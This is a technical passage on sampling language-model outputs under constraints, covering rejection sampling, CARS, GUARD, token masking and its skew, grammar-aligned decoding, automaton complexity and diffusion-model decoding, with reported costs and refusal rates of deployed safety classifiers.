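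Best-of-N has a related weakness when its scores are noisy, because the highest-scoring of many drafts is often one that the checker scored too high.

### Which checker to run first

A draft that fails one checker needs no further checks. In the running example, stopping at the first failure reduces the average number of checker calls from 20 to about 4.9 per draft, and from 1,735 to about 429 per valid answer.

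The order of the checkers matters when some use more compute than others. Suppose checker i uses cᵢ units of compute per call and rejects a share fᵢ of drafts. Running i before j uses cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ)cⱼ on average, and running j before i uses cⱼ + (1 − fⱼ)cᵢ. Starting with i uses less compute exactly when cᵢ/fᵢ is less than cⱼ/fⱼ. If failures are independent, the best order therefore runs from the least compute per rejected draft to the most, so checkers that use little compute and reject often go first. When failures are correlated, this is only a rule of thumb, and the relevant fᵢ is the rejection rate among drafts that have passed the earlier checkers.

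Suppose a quick program can check ten of the 20 rules and the other ten need a judge model. The system makes about 42 judge calls per valid answer if it runs the programs first, and 387 if it runs the judges first. A draft must pass every checker in either case, so the order does not change the output distribution.

Checkers that can evaluate a prefix also reduce the number of tokens generated. In the local version of the running example, the system can abandon a draft at its first failed paragraph. The output still follows π, and the average number of generated tokens falls from 87,000 to about 21,400.

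A cascade tests outputs against one rule using two checkers, one that uses little compute and one that uses more. The first checker screens every output, and the second examines only those the first flags. Because a pass from the first checker is final, it must miss very few violations. It can wrongly flag many outputs, since the second checker will clear most of them.

### Measured costs at Anthropic and OpenAI

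Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first generation, from 2025, raised compute costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, as Anthropic noted in its original announcement.

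Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three successors.

| System | Added compute, relative to previous generation | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

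In the two-classifier cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to it. Because the small classifier ran on every exchange, it accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already computes. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic estimates that the whole system uses roughly 1% as much compute as serving traffic to its Claude Opus 4.0 model.

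Much of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop, probably did not come from the new architecture. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the previous generation refused only 0.073%. The 0.38% was also an increase in refusals, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month-long trial on live traffic. That share includes any queries that were rightly flagged, so wrongful flags made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

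These figures cover one narrow family of rules. Twenty independent systems with the same performance would together flag about 1% of traffic and, if they shared no computation, add about 20% to compute.

OpenAI has reported similar overhead for a more flexible checker, the Safety Reasoner, a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text complies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. To limit this compute, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the Safety Reasoner reviews. It sometimes runs the review asynchronously so that users do not have to wait for the verdict. When OpenAI tests such checkers on several policies at once, it counts a result as correct only if the verdict is right for every policy, which is the right standard for a list of constraints.

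Output classifiers account for only part of the compute used for monitoring. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI also monitors all tool use by its deployed Astra model for misaligned behavior, which OpenAI says takes significant compute.

Anthropic deliberately accepted more wrongful flags with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch, including justified triggers. A new classifier later in June blocked one reported way around the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

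Better training can reduce wrongful flags without simply loosening the threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August, after the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, biology requests triggered the safeguards about 85% less often. The company says the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests and on professional research that could be misused.

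A flagged Fable 5 request is answered by a less capable model instead of being refused. The answer therefore comes from another model's distribution, and this happens far more often for some subjects than for others. The system does not redraw from Fable 5, which avoids the extra missed violations that redrawing would bring.

### Recording invalid prefixes with CARS

Plain rejection sampling can generate the same invalid prefix hundreds of times. Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling (CARS), the exact sampler that Parys and colleagues tested on the XML parser, records invalid prefixes in a tree and never generates them again. Each branch of the tree adds one token, so drafts that start with the same tokens share a path.

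If a rule allows only sums of the digits 0 and 1, such as 1+0+1, and the model writes 0++, CARS records that prefix as invalid. It also runs a token checker at every earlier position and records every other token that would have been invalid there, such as a 2 at the start or a 1 directly after the 0. In the paper's example, the invalid first tokens have a total probability of 0.30, the invalid continuations of 0 have 0.25, and 0++ has 0.09, so one draft rules out 0.64 of the model's probability. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, records only 0++ and rules out 0.09.

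For each prefix u in the tree, CARS stores s(u), the probability that the base model, continuing from u, avoids everything recorded as invalid. s(u) is 0 for an invalid prefix and 1 for a prefix the tree has no information about. For any other prefix, it is the average of s(ua) over all next tokens a, weighted by the model's probability of each token. In the next draft, CARS multiplies the model's probability of each token a after u by s(ua)/s(u).

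These ratios cancel over a complete draft, so every answer the tree has not ruled out has probability p(y)/s(root). Here s(root) is the value for the empty prefix. The probabilities of all valid answers rise by the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. After the remaining invalid drafts are rejected, the accepted drafts follow π exactly. The acceptance rate becomes Z/s(root), which can only rise as the tree grows. After the single draft in the example, s(root) is 0.36 and the acceptance rate has nearly tripled. Blocking invalid tokens without the correction factors would distort the distribution, as the next section explains.

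| Task | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 valid XML files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 440 |
| 100 new molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| 1,034 database queries | 2,126 | 1,435 | 1,146 |

*Drafts that Parys and colleagues needed with the model Llama-3.1-8B.*

CARS improves most on adaptive rejection when valid drafts are rare and the grammar is tight. Parys and colleagues report a 3.3- to 7-fold improvement on program-writing tasks whose grammars typically allowed only 1 to 20 of about 128,000 tokens at each position, but only about a 1.2-fold improvement on molecules. CARS can also help when each prompt needs only one answer, as with the database queries, which took 1.11 drafts each compared with 2.06 for plain rejection.

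Maintaining the tree took about 4% of the running time. Memory was a larger concern. Median use was 431 megabytes, but one planning task used 285 gigabytes. Parys and colleagues prove that each draft is expected to rule out no more probability than the one before it. A user can therefore stop adding to the tree after, say, 100 drafts and keep most of the benefit, and the samples remain exact.

CARS saves little when invalid drafts have few openings in common. For example, if a rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of 19-token openings. CARS also helps little when the model almost never writes anything valid. When the grammar for database test files required an unusual line about timeouts, fewer than 0.1% of CARS drafts were valid, and CARS did not produce 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts.

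Many behavioral constraints are of this kind. In the global version of the running example, a checker can reject only a complete draft, and the model will almost certainly never write the same 1,000 tokens again. In the local version, if the tokens in a failed 50-token paragraph had a typical probability of one half, that exact paragraph would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so ruling it out would have no practical effect. CARS would remain exact in both versions, but it would still need about 87 drafts, because it avoids only the drafts that would have failed through openings the model is likely to repeat.

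### Training a better proposal with GUARD

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, also redraws until a draft passes, but it draws from a copy of the base model trained to approximate π. Every output is still valid, but the outputs follow the copy's distribution restricted to valid answers, which only approximates π.

Let a be the copy's distribution, A its acceptance rate and g the distribution of the final outputs. Since g(y) equals a(y)/A for every valid answer, taking logarithms and averaging over π gives

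KL(π‖a) = KL(π‖g) − ln A.

The distance between the proposal and the target therefore equals the skew left in the outputs plus log(1/A), where 1/A is the expected number of drafts. Neither term can be negative, so the total is an upper bound on each, and training that reduces the total lowers that bound.

Training samples drafts from the current copy of the base model and makes the valid ones more likely, weighting each one to correct for the difference between the copy and the base model. As the copy improves, more drafts pass, which provides more examples to train on. If valid drafts are very rare at first, Kim and colleagues start with drafts generated from a prompt that states the constraint.

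In one experiment, 30-token texts had to contain the word "amazing". The word appeared in 0.23% of drafts from the base model, Gemma-2B, and 41.6% of drafts from the trained copy, which cut the average number of drafts needed per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. In another experiment, a story with a sad opening had to end on a clearly positive sentence, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

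Stating the rule in a prompt also raised the acceptance rate without any training, but it distorted the outputs much more than GUARD did. The word "amazing" tended to appear near the start of the text, and the outputs were less varied. Their overlap in four-token phrases measured 0.193, compared with 0.067 for GUARD and 0.057 for exact samples. GUARD's own distortion was not negligible, with KL(π‖g) at 0.63 in the keyword task. Kim and colleagues tried a further correction step that converges to π, but it did so very slowly.

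Training saves compute overall only if the model then produces enough answers. In the keyword experiment, training used 800,000 drafts and saved about 433 drafts per answer afterward, so it would break even after roughly 1,850 answers, not counting the compute needed to update the weights.

A better proposal could save many drafts when the list is long. If training raised every pass rate in the running example from 0.8 to 0.95, the average would fall from 87 drafts to 2.8. But Kim and colleagues tested only one constraint at a time, so their results do not show whether one copy can learn 20 rules together without more skew. A copy trained for one list fits another poorly, so GUARD suits an operator's fixed policy better than formatting requests that change with every message. Activation steering, covered in a later section, can supply a proposal without training a new copy for each list.

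## Blocking invalid tokens during generation

Token masking enforces constraints while the model generates text. The decoder is the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Before each pick, it removes every token that would break a constraint. This requires access to the next-token probabilities and, for each constraint, a way to check which tokens would break it.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, describe the usual procedure as a loop. The decoder works out which tokens may come next, sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and samples a token from them. It then updates its record of how far the text has progressed. Suppose the next token must be a digit, and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "7", and 0.6 to non-digit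 tokens. After masking, "4" has probability 0.75 and "7" has 0.25.

The record is usually the state of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads each token. If a title may have at most eight words, for example, the state is little more than the number of words so far. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) points out that the permitted tokens depend only on the current state. The decoder can therefore look them up without rereading the text.

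These lookups take little time. In a test by Dang, Song and colleagues (*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, 2026), masking increased Llama-3.1-8B's generation time from 1.69 to 1.83 milliseconds per token. Masking has become routine for machine-readable output such as JSON and tool calls. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) names three software libraries that provide it, and Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* describes a service that compiles a requested format into a grammar and restricts the model's output to that grammar.

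### From a product to a sum

Resampling whole drafts takes so many tokens because one failure discards the entire draft, including the parts that passed. Masking never regenerates text that has passed, so it does the work of satisfying each constraint only once.

In the local version of the running example, a system can treat each paragraph as one very long token. It draws a paragraph, checks that paragraph's rule, and redraws only that paragraph until it passes. Each paragraph takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 draws on average, so the whole answer takes 25 paragraph draws, or 1,250 tokens. Redrawing complete drafts takes about 87,000 tokens, and abandoning each draft at its first failure takes about 21,400.

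Redrawing individual paragraphs takes an average of 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/qₖ paragraph draws, whereas redrawing complete drafts takes the product of those terms in full drafts. An answer with 50 paragraphs and 50 such rules would take about 63 paragraph draws, or 3,125 tokens, compared with about 175 million tokens for complete drafts.

Resampling a paragraph until it passes produces the same distribution as listing every possible paragraph, setting the probabilities of the invalid ones to zero and rescaling the rest. It is therefore equivalent to masking whole paragraphs instead of tokens. Masking tokens discards nothing, so it would generate exactly 1,000 tokens, but the checker would have to classify every token in the vocabulary as valid or invalid 1,000 times. It would also have to determine mid-sentence which tokens can still lead to a valid paragraph. For a rule such as "do not suggest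 a dose", running a judge model on 25 finished paragraphs is far more practical.

Blocking invalid tokens helps much less with constraints that apply to the whole output. A decoder can keep a running word count, but if a rule forbids contradictions between paragraphs, a token checker can block almost nothing until the end.

### How masking distorts the distribution

Let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, given the text so far. This is the surviving mass, 0.4 in the digit example. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by Zₜ, so a complete valid answer y comes out with probability

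q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

The target distribution divides by the acceptance rate instead:

π(y) = p(y) / Z.

Z is the same for every answer, but the surviving masses depend on which tokens were generated. Dividing one formula by the other gives q(y)/π(y) = Z / (Z₁ × … × Zₙ). Masking therefore returns an answer too often if the decoder blocked a lot of probability while generating it, and too rarely if the model would probably have followed the rules without masking. q matches π only if the product of surviving masses is the same for every valid answer.

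The local version of the running example meets that condition at the paragraph level. The pass rate doesn't depend on the earlier text, so the product is always 0.8²⁰, which equals Z. Redrawing paragraphs one by one therefore samples exactly from π.

This no longer holds if the opening affects how often later paragraphs pass. Suppose the model opens half of its answers in a clinical style and half in a chatty one, and both openings are equally likely to pass. Each of the 19 later paragraphs passes 90% of the time after a clinical opening and 70% of the time after a chatty one. Redrawing paragraphs still returns chatty answers half the time. Under the target distribution, clinical answers outnumber chatty ones by (0.9/0.7)¹⁹, or about 118 to 1, so fewer than 1% are chatty. With only five later paragraphs, 22% of answers would be chatty under the target distribution, so the distortion grows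 with the number of constraints.

An operator might prefer the even mix because it keeps the unguided model's balance of styles. The distortion does more harm when masking forces the model into text it would otherwise almost never write.

### The five-bit example

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distortion with strings of five binary digits. A string is valid if it is 00000 or starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. The model writes each digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability.

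The decoder permits both digits at the first step, so it picks 0 half the time. After a first 0, it permits only another 0 at each of the four remaining steps. It blocks half of the model's probability at each of these steps, and the remaining probabilities multiply to 1/16. If the first digit is 1, the decoder never blocks anything.

| | Base probability | Product of surviving masses | With masking | Target |
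|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

Masking returns 00000 eight and a half times as often as it should. With 20 digits and the corresponding rule, it would still return all zeros half the time, while the target probability of that string would be one in 524,289.

The example comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), in which Park, Wang and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. Without masking, about 90% of its strings did. When a decoder enforced the five-digit rule by masking, only 30% did, although every output satisfied the grammar. The model had no reason to prefer either first digit, but whenever it started with 0, the mask forced it to produce 00000, which breaks the instruction in the prompt.

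### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues gave the name grammar-aligned decoding to the task of sampling from π when the constraint is a grammar. They also worked out what a decoder would have to do at each step to achieve it. If u is the text so far and a is a candidate token, then

π(a | u) is proportional to p(a | u) × V(ua),

where V(ua) is the value function, the probability that the base model, continuing from u followed by a, ends in a valid answer. Park and colleagues call this quantity expected future grammaticality. Masking uses the same formula but replaces V with 1 whenever it is above zero, so a token with one chance in a billion of a valid ending counts as much as a token that is certain to have one.

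In the five-bit example, V is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. Multiplying the model's equal probabilities by these values gives odds of 1 to 16, so 00000 gets its correct probability of 1/17.

Computing V exactly is infeasible for real text. It requires a sum over all possible endings, which in general does not simplify because the language model's probabilities depend on every earlier token. The grammar alone would allow a shortcut, since many prefixes permit the same endings.

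Park and colleagues therefore estimate V from past samples. Their algorithm, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), starts as ordinary masking. After each output, it records how much probability the mask blocked and lowers its estimate of V for every prefix of that output. In their example, the model gives an opening 0 a probability of 0.45 but would stop after five zeros only once in 100 million times. After ASAp samples 00000 once, the weight of opening with 0 falls from 0.45 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

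The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to those values as the number of samples grows. However, they don't show how many samples this takes, and the first output is no better than one from plain masking. CARS, from the previous section, keeps a similar record but rejects invalid drafts, so it is exact from its first accepted output. A later method by Lipkin and colleagues tests tokens one at a time and keeps the probability mass of the valid tokens as a weight.

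### Reading a correction from the parser

Özgü and colleagues estimate V once, in advance, with a small model called SHIM. SHIM uses information that a masking tool already has. For a programming language, the tool runs a parser, which tracks the structure of the text so far, and a lexer, which tracks progress within the current word or symbol. When the text reaches "(bv" in one of their test grammars, the parser's state shows only that an operator must follow the bracket, while the lexer's state narrows the options to "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor".

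To train SHIM, Özgü and colleagues draw 1,000 unguided drafts for each grammar and replay them through the parser. Each token gives one training example, containing the parser state, the lexer state, the token and a label for whether the finished draft was valid. A simple statistical model, such as a logistic regression, then predicts the chance of a valid ending. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each permitted token by that prediction and rescales the results. The decoder still applies the mask, so a poor prediction can skew the output without making it invalid.

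| Method | Average KL(π‖q) | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

*Averages over the 14 bit-vector grammars that Özgü and colleagues tested. The unguided model took 3.40 seconds.*

ASAp was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, so a guarantee of eventual convergence can be of little use with a practical number of samples. SHIM was even slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoids openings that force long endings. The evidence on database queries is thinner because Özgü and colleagues tried only four. On the one that combined two tables, masking was closer to the target than SHIM (0.25 against 0.38 for the logistic regression).

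These divergences may also understate the harm from masking. Özgü and colleagues compute them only over valid answers that appeared in 1,000 unguided drafts, after rescaling both distributions to that set. If half the outputs under masking are a string that the unguided model writes once in a billion times, that string will almost certainly be missing from the set and won't affect the divergence.

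SHIM needs valid drafts to learn from, and in the running example about 12 of 1,000 drafts would be valid. It also treats two prefixes as equivalent when the parser does, so it suits a grammar better than a rule about tone, which has no parser. The next section covers ways to learn V for constraints without a parser.

### Permitted tokens that lead nowhere

Most masking tools permit a token if the output can still be completed validly, however many more tokens that takes. A model can therefore keep opening brackets until it hits its token limit with the answer unfinished. Dang and colleagues measured this on function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens. Even when they generated four masked outputs in parallel and reweighted them, only 95.3% of the results were valid.

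Their remedy is to count backward from the limit. Before generation starts, the software works out which automaton states can reach a valid ending with one step left, then with two, and so on. The decoder then blocks any token that would leave too few steps to reach a valid ending. Every output was valid, and generation took 1.10 times as long as without constraints, compared with 1.08 for ordinary masking. This prevents unfinished answers but does not correct the skew, because the decoder still treats every permitted token as equally safe.

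Anthropic warns of the same problem in its service, where an answer that hits the token limit may not match the requested format. A safety refusal also takes precedence over the format.

The simplest way to enforce several constraints is to run one automaton per constraint side by side and allow a token only if every automaton allows it. Twenty constraints then need about 20 lookups per token and very little memory. But each automaton checks only that its own constraint can still be satisfied, so even without a token limit, the decoder can reach a dead end where no continuation satisfies all the constraints together.

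Suppose one rule requires an even number of words, and another requires an odd number if the answer begins with "No". Each rule's automaton allows "No" because the answer can still satisfy that rule, but no answer beginning with "No" can satisfy both. The two automata then never permit the end marker at the same time, so the model keeps writing until it reaches its token limit. It could have produced a valid answer if it had begun with "Yes".

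To avoid such traps, the decoder must determine whether all the automata accept some common continuation. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Wehar, 2025) cites a 1977 proof that this problem is PSPACE-complete in general, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

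The standard algorithm takes roughly nᵏ time for k automata of total size n. Wehar shows that no algorithm can do substantially better if an older conjecture about memory-limited computation is true. Without the conjecture, the proven minimum is only about n². A token limit makes the problem somewhat easier, but for moderate limits it is NP-complete, according to *Finite Automata Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2021), so there is still no known efficient algorithm.

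### The exponential returns as memory

The exact solution is to merge the automata into one. *Intersecting Dense Automata* (2026) describes the standard construction, in which each state of the merged automaton combines one state from every original. The software can then remove every state that cannot reach a valid ending, so the decoder will never enter a dead end. But k automata with s states each have sᵏ combinations of states.

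Suppose an answer must name each of 20 medicines once or twice. For each medicine, an automaton needs three states, for zero, one or two mentions so far, and it blocks a third mention. Merging the 20 automata produces one with 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. No smaller automaton of this type would work, because each combination of counts allows a different set of endings. If the decoder stored one bit per state for each of 100,000 tokens, the table would take up about 44 terabytes. The merged automaton therefore avoids generating exponentially many tokens, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of medicines.

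How fast the merged automaton grows depends heavily on the type of rule.

| Twenty rules | States in the merged automaton |
|---|---|
| One three-state rule for each paragraph | about 60 |
| Twenty forbidden phrases of three tokens each | at most about 60 |
| Twenty required words | about 1 million (2²⁰) |
| Twenty words, each used once or twice | about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) |

Each paragraph rule adds to the number of states in the automaton instead of multiplying it, because only one of these rules applies at a time. Forbidden phrases also add states, since the automaton only has to track how much of a forbidden phrase the latest tokens match. Required words multiply the number of states because the automaton must track which of them have already appeared.

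Merging the automata is often unnecessary. In the medicine example, a decoder that runs 20 small automata side by side cannot reach a dead end while it has enough tokens left, because the model can always add the missing names later. The merged automaton is useful only near the token limit or when satisfying one rule can make another impossible.

Shortcuts that avoid the merged automaton can also skew the output. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, study beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends them in parallel. One version groups these texts by which of the k required words they contain, and needs up to 2ᵏ model calls per token. A popular alternative groups them by how many required words they contain, and needs only about k calls. However, texts with common required words then crowd out texts with rare ones, and the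 rare words end up late in the output. Papay and Klinger largely remove this bias by adding an estimate of how improbable the remaining words are, which takes an exponential calculation in advance but no additional model calls.

Commercial services run into the same growth. According to Anthropic's documentation, each optional field in a format "roughly doubles a portion of the grammar's state space". The service accepts at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types per request, and it stops compiling after 180 seconds. It doesn't support minimum or maximum limits on numbers or text length.

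Some of the memory use comes from how the software stores the automaton. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* describes a tool-call grammar with 1,106 states, whose token table would take 824 megabytes in a standard setup. That setup failed to compile the grammar, while the paper's own engine needed 3.4 megabytes for it.

Another way to save space is to use a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once. Dang and colleagues give the example of a function with inputs x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ that must receive at least one matching pair. A deterministic automaton for this rule grows exponentially with n, while a nondeterministic one grows linearly. Their nondeterministic automaton for database queries had about 32,000 states, and the computer ran out of memory building the deterministic equivalent. However, nondeterminism helps mainly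 with rules that require at least one of several things. If 20 words are all required, even a nondeterministic automaton needs about a million states to track which are missing.

### Exact sampling for diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with an answer made up entirely of blanks, predict all positions at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat. Ordinary masking of invalid tokens fails here because the model draws each token independently. If the output must be a number, both "1." and ".1" are valid, but a model that takes its first character from ".1" and its second from "1." writes "..".

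Dang and Ermon (2026) take advantage of this independence in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*. Within one prediction step, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities at each position, which don't depend on earlier tokens. The sum over all valid endings, which is intractable for an ordinary language model, can therefore be computed in one backward pass over the positions. For each position and automaton state, the pass computes the total probability of the endings that the automaton accepts. The sampler uses these totals as an exact value function to draw a valid answer without the distortion that masking causes.

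The samples are exact for each step but not for the complete output, which takes many steps that each depend on the tokens kept earlier. Dang and Ermon note that sampling exactly from the model's overall constrained distribution remains intractable. Even within a step, sampling is only approximate if the automaton is nondeterministic, because an answer it can accept in several ways gets extra weight.

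A straightforward version added 114% to the running time because it processed positions one after another. Dang and Ermon repeatedly split the text in half and process the halves in parallel, which cuts the sequential steps for L positions from L to about log L and the added running time to 4%. On a test of real-world function calls in JSON, Dream-7B with random sampling got 69.0% right using this method, compared with 22.3% without constraints. With greedy decoding, the gain was smaller, from 63.9% to 71.5%.

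The number of states limits this method too, especially the parallel version, whose work grows with the cube of that number. For 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, Dang and Ermon enforced only the layout and the digits already filled in, which took 21 states. They left out the actual rules of Sudoku, which would have required an exponentially larger automaton. Dream-7B's accuracy with greedy decoding still rose from 36.4% to 92.4%, partly because the unconstrained model often overwrote the given digits.

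Ahmed and colleagues enforced the full rules on 9×9 puzzles with ten missing digits, and solved all of them with Llama3-8B. They replaced the automaton with a logical circuit, which can be exponentially smaller for some constraints. The method still works only for constraints that someone can write down as logic.

### Rules that no token checker can express

In principle, an automaton exists for every yes-or-no rule on answers of limited length, because it could simply list all the valid answers. For a 1,000-token answer such a list is impossibly long, so a usable token rule needs some compact pattern in the text itself. Many behavioral rules have none:

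- Whether a statement is true depends on facts outside the text. A decoder can force an answer to contain the word "bleeding", but the model can satisfy that with "does not cause bleeding".
- Whether an answer identifies a private person depends on who the reader can recognize. A list of names misses "the mayor's youngest daughter".
- Tone, persona and helpful intent depend on meaning, which the same words can carry or lack in different contexts.
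- Consistency between paragraphs depends on everything that the text implies, as well as what it states.

Dang and Ermon found errors of this type even in function calls. A user asked the model to set an air conditioner to cool and didn't mention the fan. The model set the fan to high, while the reference answer was medium. Both values are legal, so the automaton allowed both.

Even a perfect token checker would help little with such rules, because almost any beginning can still lead to a valid answer. A tutor who must not reveal the solution may start with "The answer is", since "for you to find" could follow. The checker would permit nearly every token until the next one would break the rule, and then force an awkward ending.

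Blocking individual tokens can miss much toxic text. Ahmed and colleagues blocked a list of profanities and slurs in Llama3-8B and gave it prompts that tended to provoke toxic text. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in several attempts fell only from 38.3% to 32.4%. Masking can replace the last word of an insult, but only after the model has written the rest of the sentence. When they applied the same list to whole continuations, with weights to bring the outputs closer to π, the share fell to 28.0%.

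## Guiding each token by the chance of finishing validly

A decoder could completely remove the skew caused by masking, and would never have to discard a draft, if it had the probability of a valid ending after each candidate token, but that probability is hard to obtain.

### Exact sampling with the value function

Let V*(u) be the exact value function at prefix u, with the star to distinguish it from estimates. For the empty prefix, V* equals the acceptance rate Z. For a complete answer, it is 1 if the answer is valid and 0 if not. Every other value is the average of the values one token later:

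V*(u) = Σ p(a | u) × V*(ua), summed over all next tokens a.

Written out in full, the rule from grammar-aligned decoding is to draw token a after prefix u with probability

π(a | u) = p(a | u) × V*(ua) / V*(u).

The averaging rule makes these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a complete answer y is their product over all its tokens. Each V* in a numerator except the last cancels with the next denominator, leaving p(y) × V*(y) / V*(empty prefix). This equals p(y)/Z for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, so the outputs follow the target distribution exactly. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) derive the same rule from Bayes' theorem and identify it as a Doob h-transform, a standard tool for conditioning a random process on a future event.

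The correction at each token can be very small. In the running example, V* rises from 0.0115 to 1 along every valid answer, a factor of 87. Over 1,000 tokens, that is an average factor of about 1.0045 per token.

### Coverage of answers and coverage of tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues explain why this takes less sampling in terms of coverage, the largest factor by which the target distribution raises a probability above the base model's. Sequence-level coverage is the maximum of π(y)/p(y) over complete answers. For yes-or-no constraints, this ratio is 1/Z for every valid answer, so sequence-level coverage equals the expected number of drafts under redrawing. Token-level coverage is the maximum of π(a | u)/p(a | u) over all prefixes and next tokens. If a decoder draws tokens from the base model and accepts them in proportion to V*, the number of draws it needs per token is about the token-level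 coverage.

Suppose the model writes H random bits and only the string of all zeros is valid. The target gives that string probability 1 and the model gives it 2⁻ᴴ, so sequence-level coverage is 2ᴴ. At each step, the target gives 0 a probability of 1 and the model gives it 1/2, so token-level coverage is only 2. Botta and colleagues calculate that redrawing complete strings takes 2ᴴ × H model calls on average, while redrawing one bit at a time with a perfect prefix checker takes 2H. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

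In the global version of the running example, if no paragraph raises V* by more than a factor of 1.25, a system that draws paragraphs and accepts them in proportion to V* would need 25 paragraph draws, or 1,250 tokens, the same as in the local version. Redrawing complete answers takes 87,000 tokens.

Using only a yes-or-no prefix checker skews the output as masking does, though sometimes negligibly. Botta and colleagues give the example of a string of random bits that must include at least one 0. The checker rules out a bit only when every bit before the last is 1, so the string 11…10 appears twice as often as any other valid string. With 20 bits, this changes about one output in a million.

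### Where the difficulty goes

Constrained generation is still hard in general, because something has to compute V*. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that can only draw drafts and score complete ones must score a number of drafts proportional to the sequence-level coverage. Their proof hides a small random set of favored answers among equally likely ones. Until the algorithm draws a favored answer, it can't learn from the scores where the others are. Redrawing is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible general method when a checker can judge only complete drafts.

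Botta and colleagues prove a similar limit for algorithms that may query the model on any prefix. In their construction, a string of H bits is valid if it has an even number of ones. The model writes H − 1 random bits and then picks the last bit to make the count odd, except after one secret string, where it makes the count even. Only one valid string has nonzero probability, and querying the model on a wrong guess at the secret string rules out only that guess. Botta and colleagues put the expected number of calls at 2ᴴ⁻¹ or more. A search in random order would find the secret string in about half that many calls on average, so the constant looks too high by a factor of two, but the growth is exponential either way.

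A perfect prefix checker, as Botta and colleagues define it, would not help with this task. It depends on the rule but not the model, and every unfinished string can still reach an even count. The value function V* would solve the task immediately, because it is zero for any prefix that departs from the secret string. V* depends on the model as well as the rule, which is one reason it is much harder to obtain.

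Botta and colleagues also show that the rule alone can make valid outputs hard to find. Suppose each of H random bits decides whether to include a particular number, and the included numbers must add up to a given total. Checking an answer takes only addition, but finding one is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A perfect prefix checker would again reduce the work to at most about 2H model calls, so computing its output must itself be NP-hard.

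Computing V* exactly is even harder. Pachet and Roy's hardness proof uses a simple length rule and a complicated model. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that the calculation is equally hard even when the model draws every token independently, if the rule is an arbitrary context-free grammar, which can describe nested structures such as brackets.

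The calculation is easy when a limited number of states can summarize everything that matters about the model and the rule. A program can then work backward from the end and store V* for every state. Nie and colleagues test this on strings of 30 bits with at most 15 ones, written by a model that chooses 1 with probability 0.7. Masking lets the model use up its ones early and then forces zeros. The first bit is a 1 in 70% of masked strings, when the correct figure is 48.2%, and the total variation distance from the target is 0.909. A table covering 496 states removes the error and takes under a millisecond to build. A cap on how often an answer may mention a price has the same form, but no table that small can capture how a real language model depends on its earlier text.

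### One value for twenty constraints

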